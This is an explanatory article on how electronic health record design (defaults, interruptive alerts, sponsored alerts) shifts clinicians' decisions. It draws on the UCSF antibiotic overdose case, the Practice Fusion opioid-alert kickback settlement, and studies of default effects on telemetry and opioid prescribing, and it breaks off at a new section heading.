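# How clinical software shifts clinicians' decisions: defaults, anchoring, alert fatigue and automation bias

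## How an order passes through clinical software

Most hospitals now use an electronic record, the software in which clinicians read a patient's data, write notes and order drugs and tests. Robert Wachter, a physician and patient-safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), estimated in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that 10% of American hospitals and doctors' offices worked digitally in 2008 and probably more than 70% did by 2015, after some $30 billion in federal incentives.

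These systems store information and also provide decision support, which is any software function that offers a clinician patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Their order screens also present choices, and no layout is neutral, because some drug has to come first in the list and each box has to start either ticked or unticked. Choice architecture is the arrangement, labelling and preselection of the options people choose from. A nudge is a change in choice architecture intended to shift decisions while leaving every option open and payments unchanged. Ticking the cheaper of two equivalent drugs in advance is a nudge, but deleting the more expensive one from the menu isn't, because it removes an option.

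### An antibiotic order in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy came into UCSF's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease, and his evening medicines included a common antibiotic, Septra, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). His usual dose was one pill twice a day. The doctor who ordered it did not notice that the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports from a talk by Wachter that one 160 mg pill became 38.5 pills. An order for 160 mg per kilogram comes to one pill per kilogram, so the boy evidently weighed about 38.5 kg.

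The unit on that screen acted as a default, the option that takes effect if the clinician changes nothing. Hospitals use defaults widely, mostly to save time and standardise care. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency that collects reports of medical errors, gives the example of a hospital presetting the drug, dose and way of giving it for a healthy patient who needs pain relief after surgery. Such presets are often part of an order set, a prepared list of orders for a common situation, with some boxes already ticked. Milligrams per kilogram is a reasonable preset for children, whose doses often scale with weight, but it was wrong for a boy who already took a fixed dose as a pill.

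The software detected the overdose and warned the doctor and then the pharmacist, but each clicked out of the warning. Both warnings were interruptive alerts, which stop clinicians' work until they respond, and both ended in an override, in which the clinician continues with the order despite the alert. The number of alerts helps explain the overrides. Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000, or more than 6,000 a day between them. Seegert notes that the system also didn't separate grave warnings from trivial ones. Colleagues had also advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site. Alert fatigue is the usual name for the decline in appropriate responses that so many alerts cause.

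A hard stop, an alert that blocks the order until the clinician meets a condition or another person approves it, might have stopped the order at that point. *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), suggests a "catastrophic dose limit" for hospitals that do not reliably record patients' weights. The limit is meant to force a pause before a massive overdose, and could catch an error such as a dose 39 times the usual amount. It is too crude to determine the right dose for any patient.

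The order went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed the pills. In the Lean Blog interview, Wachter says the technician who used to pour pills from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. A young nurse working on an unfamiliar floor received the pills and thought the number was odd. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). She also wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. Then she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner showed that the order called for 38 more.

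She took this as confirmation. But a barcode check only compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order on file. It doesn't check whether the order is right for the patient, so a drug that matches a wrong order still passes. The nurse later told Wachter that "the system around me kept giving me signals that it was right". The boy swallowed the pills. Some hours later he had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care.

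### What one case can show

Wachter counts five or six points at which someone could have caught the error in the San Francisco case, but those checks were not independent. The pharmacist, as Wachter's interviewer recalled from his book *The Digital Doctor*, knew the doctor was good and assumed the order belonged to a new protocol. The nurse knew that it had passed a doctor and a pharmacist. Each person downstream treated the earlier approvals as evidence, so one mistake weakened every later check. If five independent checks each missed one gross overdose in ten, only one such error in 100,000 would reach a patient. That estimate can be far too low when the checks depend on one another, and a single well-documented case is enough to establish that they can.

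This case cannot show how often this happens or which step mattered most, since nobody can rerun the evening with a different dose field or fewer alerts. The case was published because it was unusual. In *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015), Wachter said that he recognised it as perfect for his purpose while sitting in the hospital's own inquiry, and that he doubted he would have got permission to publish it if the boy had died.

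The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority examined 324 reports of problems with software defaults. Of these, 314 described an error that did no harm and four described temporary harm. The most common problem was a wrong time (200 reports), while 71 reports involved a wrong dose. PSNet describes another case that, like the San Francisco one, combined a default with a dismissed alert. A resident new to the ordering system overrode a warning about a very high dose of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin, on a screen that preset the drug to three times a day. The patient suffered temporary toxicity, and the hospital changed the default to once daily.

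Reports like these include only errors that someone noticed and filed, and they don't count the orders in which the default was right. It is also hard to determine whether technology caused an error. In an interview with Sehgal, Wachter cites a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thinks the figure is too low, because many reviewers would blame a doctor who missed a warning after 57 others that day. He is equally firm that computerised care is safer overall than paper, and says he would not go to a hospital without it.

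### Heuristic, bias and the standard between them

A default effect may explain what the doctor did in this story, alert fatigue what the pharmacist did, and automation bias (giving automated advice more weight than its reliability warrants) what the nurse did. But people offer such explanations much more freely once they know that a story ended badly.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present in each case. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They agreed on which biases were present little more than chance would produce, with a kappa between 0.000 and 0.044, where 0 is chance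 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Knowing the outcome also changes how doctors judge the quality of care. For *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues sent 191 Dutch doctors descriptions of emergency care, randomly assigned to have a good ending, a bad ending or none. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% called the care adequate after a good ending and 84% after no ending, but only 44% after a bad one. Doctors who read the bad ending put its probability at 32%, against 15% among those who read no ending. In a headache case, where the care had been excellent, the ending made no difference. Hindsight therefore probably distorts judgment most when the quality of care is debatable. Giving 39 pills was clearly an error, but the seizure is a poor guide to whether a pharmacist facing thousands of pop-ups was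 wrong to click past one of them.

A heuristic is a shortcut that usually works. *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) describes one for deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack needs the coronary care unit. The doctor first checks the electrocardiogram for a particular abnormality and, if it is there, admits the patient at once. If it is not, the doctor asks about chest pain, then about a few other predictors. The heuristic ignores much of the available information, but it works because the first sign is so reliable.

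A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, so a single slip does not count. Amoretti and Lalumera report that the usual standard in the literature is a norm of logic or statistics, and they argue that a habit which violates the norm in the abstract may still be reliable in the setting where clinicians use it. Medical teaching often uses a looser definition. In the glossary of *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020), a cognitive bias occurs when a shortcut leads to misdiagnosis or inappropriate treatment. This definition relies on hindsight, because the same habit can count as a bias or a sound heuristic depending on how the case turns out.

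The nurse's case shows why we need to choose a standard before calling a decision biased. Judged against the correct dose, she made an error, but a single error cannot show a bias. She can also be judged against how often orders are right once a doctor and a pharmacist have passed them. If nearly all of them are right, she had strong grounds to presume that this one was too, though perhaps not strong enough once she saw that it called for 39 pills. Her clearest mistake was to treat the barcode match as evidence about the dose. She misunderstood what the scanner checks, and Wachter admits that he had not understood this either until he analysed the case. A clearer message on the scanner might correct that misunderstanding, but a lecture on cognitive bias probably would not.

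The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, about whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for trusting a system that was right the last twenty times but is wrong this time.

To study defaults, researchers can often use consistency as their standard. If two groups of similar patients get different orders only because a box was already ticked for one group, the default changed the decision, and researchers can tell this without knowing which order was better.

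### How researchers measure the effect of a screen

Showing that a tick changed a decision requires a comparison, usually between an old version of a screen and a new one. The plainest way to state the result is in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Relative figures on their own can make a small effect look large. In the Dutch abdominal case, the bad ending lowered the share of favourable verdicts from 88% to 44%, a drop of 44 percentage points, or half. A drop from 2% to 1% is also a fall by half, but it changes the decision for only one patient in a hundred.

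The strongest of the common designs is the cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as clinics, wards or all of one doctor's patients, to the new screen or the old one. Randomising individual patients is often unsatisfactory because a doctor who gets used to the new screen with one patient may carry the habit over to the next. The main weakness of cluster trials is that even thousands of patients may provide rather little information, since patients in the same clinic tend to get similar treatment. If each cluster has *m* patients and a share *ρ* of the variation in outcomes lies between clusters, the effective sample size is the actual number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 20 clinics of 100 patients each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 independent ones.

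Many hospitals change the software and compare the months before with the months after. A before-and-after study is cheap and can cover every order in the hospital, but its result also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If a children's hospital switches its dose field from milligrams per kilogram to milligrams in the same month that a new class of residents arrives, either could explain a change in the number of dosing errors. Hospitals also tend to act after a bad spell, which often would have passed without the change.

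An interrupted time series deals with part of this. Researchers take many measurements before and after the change, estimate the trend that was already under way, and check whether the level or the slope shifts when the new screen goes live. That way, they don't credit the software with a slow improvement that began a year earlier. But a new guideline or a drug shortage in the same month would still look like an effect of the screen, unless there is a comparison hospital that had the same guideline or shortage and kept its old software.

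In a vignette experiment, clinicians decide about written or simulated cases instead of real patients. Both bias studies above used written cases. Researchers can assign one detail at random and hold everything else constant, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference in decisions, but much less sure that the difference would be as large at work. Plaum and colleagues invited all 767 emergency physicians in the Netherlands, including trainees, and asked them to set aside 20 to 30 minutes in a quiet place. Of those invited, 149 took part. By contrast, the pharmacist in San Francisco shared a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues, and alerts came up on nearly every order.

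## What it means for an interface to exploit a bias

A study can show that a screen changed an order without showing that anyone did anything wrong. To say that an interface exploits clinicians is to make a further claim about its designer, and the claim is only useful if someone can check it. It breaks down into four conditions:

1. The design shifts decisions, compared with another screen the designer could have used.
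2. The shift does not come from giving clinicians better reasons.
3. The designer intends the shift, or at least expects it.
4. The shift serves an interest that the clinician or the patient would not endorse if they knew about it.

Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can use the comparisons already described to show that a design shifts decisions. To find out whether an alert works by giving reasons, they can check whether its effect depends on the patient. An informative alert should raise prescribing among patients who need the drug but not among others, so an equal rise in both groups suggests that the alert works in some other way. Emails, contracts and sales forecasts can show what the designer expected. Researchers can learn whether people would endorse the purpose by describing the arrangement to clinicians and patients, including who paid for it, and asking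 them.

An interface can mislead clinicians even when they reason well. A doctor who assumes that a prompt in the electronic record reflects medical guidelines is usually right, so the assumption is a sound heuristic. A designer can exploit it as easily as a bias by putting unreliable advice where clinicians have learned to expect reliable advice.

### The Practice Fusion alert

The best-documented case is a set of alerts about pain that ran in American doctors' offices from July 2016 to spring 2019. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic health record for free and earned part of its revenue from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. Most details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal with prosecutors. Prosecutors called the company that paid for the pain alerts only "Pharma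 Co. X", but the American Medical Association's *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2021) identifies it as Purdue Pharma. Purdue sold extended-release opioids, which last longer than immediate-release ones and carry a greater risk of overdose.

Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in autumn 2013. One early idea was to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but the companies did not pursue it. By 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion pitched an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids or who took immediate-release ones. Practice Fusion forecast a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times Purdue's cost. It later revised the forecast to 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue. The employee who built the forecast told colleagues to leave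 the return out of the written proposal and talk the client through it.

In a contract that took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and the rest for an analysis of past data. Purdue's marketing department supplied the money and helped with the design. Its director of e-marketing proposed a box for recording that the doctor had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt a second look at the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing extended-release opioids, approved a draft that listed them as a treatment option.

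That same month the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if a patient needed an opioid, to start with an immediate-release one. People at both companies read the guideline while designing the alert. They left its recommendations out, although the contract committed them to following national guidelines.

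The finished product used three alerts in sequence. The first prompted the doctor to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain and its effects if the patient had two scores of at least four out of ten within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan and supplied a menu of nine entries, one of which was opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids.

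The menu was misleading because it presented extended-release opioids as equal to physical therapy and ordinary painkillers, even for patients with moderate pain or no previous opioid use. It doesn't look like a trick, since the entries were in alphabetical order and opioid therapy came sixth. But the earlier steps had already directed doctors' attention to the pain before they reached the menu.

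In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and that prescribing was shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also presented data showing that extended-release opioids did worst of the treatments compared, with only 39% of patients reporting less pain. This comparison is weak evidence, since patients on these drugs probably had more stubborn pain to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it ran for over two more years, and the alert appeared about 230 million times in all.

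### What the company admitted

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. About $26.4 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the pain alert. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies, taking kickbacks and conspiring to take them, and agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if it complied with the agreement. Practice Fusion admitted the facts in the criminal case, including that it took the money in return for an alert meant to increase opioid sales.

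The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims. In the *Settlement Agreement*, the Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion had made fourteen such arrangements with drug companies between 2013 and 2017, including the pain alert. The drug companies allegedly helped to choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and in some cases wrote the text. Practice Fusion did not admit liability for the other thirteen, and no court ruled on them. The payment also settled claims that the company had misrepresented its software to get it certified, so the amount does not measure the harm the alerts did.

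Practice Fusion also admitted less than it first appears about whether the pain alert caused any prescriptions. It admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But doctors who see more patients in pain also trigger more pain alerts, so the difference could exist even if the alert had no effect. A heading in the Statement of Facts does attribute additional prescriptions to the alert. However, under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit that the alerts caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions" only if it broke the agreement.

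The deal also required an outside organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before release. The Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required the reviewer to use medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor, and to ensure that each alert was medically appropriate and "commercially neutral". According to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), prosecutors alleged that the company had denied the reviewer adequate access to information and witnesses, failed to pay some of the reviewer's expenses, and failed to replace the reviewer after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement, but accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

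### How much the alert changed prescribing

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, provide an independent estimate of the alert's effect on prescribing. They compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the pain alert existed with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. Their data were annual drug claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. They calculated how much prescribing changed in each group and attributed the difference between the two changes to the alert.

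From 2016 to 2018, Practice Fusion's doctors had about 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than expected from the comparison group, or roughly 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year. Average annual claims fell from 16.2 to 13.7 among Practice Fusion's doctors and from 17.5 to 13.9 among the comparison doctors, so the alert seems to have slowed a decline that was already under way. Claims for short-acting opioids, which Purdue was not trying to promote, showed no significant change.

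An extra 0.8 claims a year for each of 5,401 doctors comes to about 13,000 claims over three years. That total covers only Medicare patients and a small share of the 97,000 providers who had received the alert by late 2016, so the government's figure of "tens of thousands" is plausible, though the original deal didn't require Practice Fusion to concede it.

The main doubt is whether the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the alert. Li and Zhou tested how sensitive their result is to that assumption. It remains significant at the 5% level if the year-to-year divergence after the alert began was up to three-quarters of the largest divergence before it. If the two were equal, the result is significant only at the 10% level. This is fairly good evidence for an observational study, but much weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

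The gap persisted after Practice Fusion removed the alert, averaging 11.6% from 2019 to 2021. It was about as large among doctors who had moved to a new city and so would have had mostly new patients, which suggests that continued requests from addicted patients do not explain it. Li and Zhou conclude that the alert changed doctors' habits, which would mean that removing a bad alert does not undo its effect.

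### Sponsored alerts and hospital defaults

The pain alert meets all four conditions, though the evidence for the shift itself is the least certain. But a sponsored alert is not always exploitation. Practice Fusion also tested an alert with the drug company Merck that told doctors when a patient might be due for a vaccine. The American Medical Association reports that the test involved more than 20,000 providers, divided into intervention and control groups, and led to a 73% increase in recorded vaccinations. This alert gave doctors a relevant fact they might have overlooked, and most patients would presumably welcome the reminder. The association questions whether a drug company should influence decisions about care even when the result is good. That worry is reasonable because a company that sponsors a useful alert can later sponsor a harmful one.

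A hospital default chosen for patients' benefit can satisfy every condition except the last. When the hospital in the phenytoin case changed its preset from three times a day to once a day, it meant to change what doctors ordered, and the new preset could work without persuading anyone. The last condition is not met because doctors and patients would both endorse the purpose.

Defaults that save money are harder to judge. Preselecting the cheaper of two equivalent drugs doesn't harm the patient, and most people would probably accept it if the hospital told them. But if the cheaper drug had more side effects and the hospital kept the savings, many patients would object, and the default would then be exploitative even if nobody had paid a kickback. Approval from the hospital's doctors wouldn't settle whether the default was exploitative, because the patients bear the side effects.

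Some defaults have no purpose. A vendor might ship an order screen with a sleeping pill preset to 30 tablets because a programmer had to put some number in the field. This preset could do more harm than many deliberate defaults, but the vendor isn't exploiting anyone. If the vendor later notices that the preset sells more tablets and keeps it for that reason, the screen becomes exploitative even though the software hasn't changed.

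### Does unavoidable influence excuse steering?

A common defence of nudging starts from the fact that no order screen is neutral. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Every order screen has to arrange its options in some way.
2. Any such arrangement shifts some decisions compared with another arrangement.
3. So anyone who designs an order screen influences decisions.
4. People do nothing wrong when they do what they cannot avoid.
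5. So it is not wrong to steer clinicians through the design of a screen.

The first three steps are broadly right about menus and tick boxes, although a designer can often reduce their influence. For example, the designer can leave every box unticked and require a choice, though this adds clicks. The steps don't apply to alerts, because a designer can leave an alert out. Practice Fusion's health record worked without the pain alert until July 2016.

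Even with menus, where designers can't avoid having some influence, they can usually choose its direction. The fact that some influence is unavoidable therefore doesn't excuse exploiting a bias, just as having to invest the money somewhere doesn't excuse a trustee who invests it in her brother's company.

Defenders of nudging can reply that they never meant to excuse steering doctors in every direction. They are answering critics who think hospitals should not steer doctors at all and should leave the screen as it is. The defenders argue that leaving it alone keeps whatever defaults the vendor shipped, which also steer doctors. Since some default has to apply, they say, the hospital should choose the one that is best for most patients, and a doctor who disagrees can change it.

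This is a good answer to that critic, but it requires dropping the claim that steering is unobjectionable in itself. Someone then has to decide what is best for patients, and that person may have a budget to meet or a sponsor to please. The doctor's freedom to choose otherwise isn't much of a safeguard either. Practice Fusion's alert removed no options and paid doctors nothing, so it counts as a nudge by the usual definition.

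### Drug-company messages since 2021

In 2021 the American Medical Association's advisers knew of no advertisements in the five largest electronic health record systems, which together had 85% of the market. The association found little evidence that advertising was spreading, but its board recommended opposing all drug promotion in these systems.

Companies now sell such messages openly. Ensora Health (2025) tells users of its prescribing software that they may see advertisements and coupons while prescribing, chosen partly by which drugs the patient takes or is about to take. BriefGlance's *Pharma Ads Enter the Exam Room Through Your Doctor's EHR* (2026) reports a deal that lets the advertising firm PulsePoint automatically sell ad space in the records of health systems connected to another company, Flora Health. Practice Fusion's parent company, Allscripts, is now called Veradigm, and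 its *Higher Frequency for Higher Impact* (2025) promotes more frequent advertising to doctors.

It is hard to tell how many doctors see these messages. EMARKETER's *Pharma’s point-of-care ad spend tops $1B* gives a spending total that also includes waiting-room screens and pharmacy counters. The available figures on the messages' effect come from sellers. ConnectiveRx's *Point-of-Care Strategies for Pharma* advertises average increases in prescriptions of 11.9% across eight programmes and 11.5% across another 27. Even if these figures are accurate, they don't establish that the messages exploited a bias, because a lower price is a real reason to choose a drug. The messages in the eight programmes included current information on which drugs insurers cover, and those in the 27 included savings offers for patients.

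### Would disclosure be enough?

The pain alert would probably have failed if it had disclosed that a maker of extended-release opioids had paid for it and helped to write it, because few doctors would have trusted its advice. Li and Zhou also found that the lasting effect on prescribing was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention, whereas state limits on opioid supply made no such difference. This suggests that knowledge helps, but the finding concerns news of a scandal, and a small label on a busy screen may have much less effect. States where the settlement drew more attention may also have differed in other ways.

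A label only works if doctors notice it and think it applies to them. In a 2026 qualitative study by Tennant and colleagues, as summarised by the medical-education site Omnicuris, clinicians had strong ethical concerns about drug advertisements in electronic records but little awareness of them. The American Medical Association reports that most physicians believe industry marketing does not affect them, and a doctor who believes this has no reason to discount a sponsored message. Ensora Health states on a user forum that its sponsored content is not decision support, but a patient is unlikely to see the statement there.

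Disclosure also doesn't change the content. Even with the sponsor's name at the top, the pain menu would still have offered extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken an opioid. Each doctor would have had to decide alone, during a visit, how much to distrust it. A reviewer with no stake in the drug could have checked the menu against the CDC guideline once, before any doctor saw it.

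## Default effects: why preselected options are chosen

The default effect is the difference between how often people choose an option when it is preselected and how often they choose it when it isn't. If doctors order a blood test for 60% of patients when the box starts ticked and for 25% when it starts empty, the default effect is 35 percentage points.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets on defaults in consumer, environmental and other decisions, covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. But the results varied widely. Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and a significant effect in the opposite direction in two. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a preselected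 option will affect choices on a particular order screen. Predicting that effect requires knowing why people keep defaults.

### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

One reason clinicians keep preselected options is that changing them takes work. In *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* (Ancker, Gossey and colleagues, 2020), writing a prescription took nine keystrokes with the recommended default and 24 if the prescriber changed it. A doctor who is running late may accept a slightly wrong quantity to save 15 keystrokes.

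Another explanation is that people take the default as a recommendation. A resident who finds a box already ticked in the hospital's own order set may reasonably assume that a senior colleague ticked it for a reason.

The default can also become the reference point against which people compare the alternatives. Losses from a reference point usually weigh more than gains of the same size. Removing heart monitoring that is already ticked feels like taking protection away from the patient, whereas leaving an empty box unticked doesn't. The doctor may also imagine having to explain the removal later. In *Partitioning default effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues produced default effects in three experiments and found that reference points can play a major part in them. They trace this to the questions people ask themselves while deciding, which depend on the option they start from.

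The three mechanisms lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes the screen or the person using it:

| | Effort | Implied recommendation | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping and changing the default take the same number of clicks | The effect disappears | The effect remains | The effect remains |
| The screen shows who set the default | No change | The effect grows if doctors trust the source and shrinks if they don't | Little change |
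| The doctor already has a firm view | Small effect, because a few clicks rarely outweigh a firm view | Small effect, because the recommendation adds little | Small effect, because the doctor compares options with their own plan |

A firm prior view weakens the default effect whichever mechanism is at work, so this weakening can't show which mechanism is responsible. It does suggest that defaults matter most when the doctor has no strong preference. To separate the mechanisms, a hospital could build a screen on which keeping and changing the default each take one click, then add a randomly assigned note naming either the hospital's pharmacists or the software vendor as the default's source. The studies of working records described below did not do this, so they can show how much orders changed but not how much each mechanism contributed.

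Jachimowicz and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Across their datasets, defaults were more effective when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. However, the studies also differed in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned these features.

None of the three mechanisms explains why a doctor keeps a default she never notices. The doctor in the San Francisco case overlooked the preset dose unit, so she can't have taken it as advice or weighed the effort of changing it. Making the unit more conspicuous might have prevented that error, but it would do little when doctors see a default and choose to keep it.

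### A worked example: heart monitoring

Telemetry is continuous remote monitoring of a patient's heart rhythm. Doctors often order it for patients who don't need it, which adds cost and leads to unnecessary tests. In *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering*, Rubins, Boxer and colleagues studied a hospital whose admission order set for internal-medicine residents had telemetry preselected. The hospital removed this default in autumn 2017 because of high rates of inappropriate use.

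In the 8.5 months before the change, residents using this order set ordered telemetry on admission for 79.1% of patients. In the 7.5 months afterwards, they ordered it for 21.3%, a drop of 57.8 percentage points. The analysis covered 1,163 patients.

Of 100 typical patients, about 21 get telemetry whether or not the box starts ticked, and another 21 don't get it either way. The remaining 58 get it only if the box starts ticked. This breakdown assumes that similar patients came in before and after the change, and that no doctor orders telemetry only when the box starts empty.

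We should treat 58 points as an upper estimate of the tick's effect, because nobody randomised the residents or their patients. The hospital removed the tick because it was worried about overuse, and the same worry may have led supervisors to discourage telemetry in other ways.

Several details still suggest that removing the tick caused most of the fall. Rubins and colleagues followed two other order sets whose telemetry settings stayed the same, one with the box ticked and one without, and found no significant change in either. That makes a hospital-wide campaign an unlikely explanation, though a message aimed only at residents could still have played a part. In an analysis limited to the 60 days on each side of the change, which leaves less time for other influences, orders fell from 76% to 23%, or 53 percentage points. Residents also do not appear to have switched to an order set where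 telemetry was still ticked, since the number of patients admitted through the residents' set rose slightly, from 266 to 295.

A hospital can get stronger evidence of a default's effect, without randomising anyone, by changing the default and then changing it back. The systematic review *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* describes a study that did this with orders for platelet counts after blood transfusions. Doctors ordered the count for 7% of patients before researchers changed the default, 59.4% afterwards, and 7.5% once the original default was restored. Any other explanation would have to account for both the rise and the fall, and for their timing.

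One would also expect defaults to have a large effect on generic prescribing. Ancker and colleagues cite two before-and-after studies, one of a redesigned prescribing screen, in which the share of generic prescriptions rose after a new default was introduced. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, so doctors seldom have a medical reason to override the default. For the same reason, we can infer little from these studies about whether a default would work for a drug that doctors have doubts about.

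### Default quantities for opioids

Doctors can adjust a preset number, whereas they can only keep or remove a preselected tick. Researchers have studied preset numbers mostly in prescriptions for opioid tablets, because leftover tablets can lead to addiction or overdose.

In *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (2018), Delgado, Shofer and colleagues studied two emergency departments where doctors had previously typed in the number of opioid tablets. After the departments introduced a default of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. Prescriptions for 20 tablets fell from 22.8% to 16.1%, and those for 11 to 19 fell from 33.5% to 20.1%.

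These two falls total 20.1 points, while prescriptions for 10 tablets rose by 22.7. The other 2.6 points must have come from prescriptions for fewer than 10 or more than 20 tablets, so the default may have raised the quantity for a few patients who would otherwise have received fewer than 10. This was also a before-and-after comparison at a time when American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids, and that trend probably accounts for part of the change.

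Montoy and colleagues avoided much of that problem by randomising. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they randomly assigned two Californian emergency departments a default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or no default, and made a new random assignment every four weeks for 20 weeks. They also recorded prescribing for eight weeks before and after, under the departments' usual defaults of 12 and 20 tablets. Doctors could always change the number.

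Default tablet counts had a modest effect on opioid prescribing. According to MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing*, 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 prescriptions, and each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 extra tablets prescribed. If clinicians had accepted every default, the figure would have been 1. They may have accepted the default in about a fifth of cases and ignored it in the rest. Or they may have usually changed the number but stayed too close to the default, which would be anchoring.

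HCPLive's *Altering EHR settings reduces amount prescribed opioids* reports that doctors prescribed 1.8 fewer opioid tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 10, and also 1.8 fewer than with a default of 15. Raising the default from 10 to 15 therefore seems to have made almost no difference. In one comparison, doctors prescribed 1.4 more tablets with the lower default.

The study covered many prescriptions but only ten randomised periods, five in each department, so an unusual month could have affected the results. Comparisons with the defaults of 12 and 20 are weaker still, because each of those defaults applied in only one department and outside the randomised periods. They include the comparison with the largest difference HCPLive reports, 2.9 tablets between the defaults of 5 and 20.

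In 2018 two New York healthcare organisations set the default for new prescriptions of short-acting opioids to 12 tablets, a three-day supply. One was an academic practice with many specialties, and the other was a network of primary care clinics for poorer patients. Ancker and colleagues studied 22,113 patients at the two organisations, using an interrupted time series to separate the default's effect from the national decline in opioid prescribing.

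At the academic practice, the share of prescriptions for three days or less averaged about 12% before the change and 31% after it. In the time series analysis, the default accounted for only 11 points of this 19-point increase, because the share had already been rising since the CDC published its opioid guideline in 2016.

At the clinics, about 44% of prescriptions were already this short, and the new default had no statistically significant effect. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the clinics had little room to improve. They may be right, but the data don't show that the clinics responded less than the academic practice. The estimated rise at the clinics was 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 17), and this interval includes the 11-point rise at the academic practice.

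The quantity field had also been blank at the clinics, while at the academic practice it had often contained a supply for 7 or 30 days. Part of the improvement at the practice may therefore have come from removing a bad default. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) studied removal on its own and report that opioid prescribing fell in one emergency department after it deleted the default quantity for its most commonly prescribed opioid. They compared only the four months before with the four months after, so their result could include a trend already under way.

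In Ancker's study, both organisations emailed their staff beforehand to explain the new default and the guideline behind it, and prescribing at the academic practice still shifted. So a default can work even when doctors have been told what it is for, as one would expect if they treat it as a recommendation. At the clinics, the default cut the keystrokes needed to write a short prescription from 24 to nine, but doctors wrote 147 short prescriptions in the six months after the change, compared with 148 in the six months before. Saving effort evidently did not lead to many more short prescriptions, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

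### Forcing a choice instead of preselecting one

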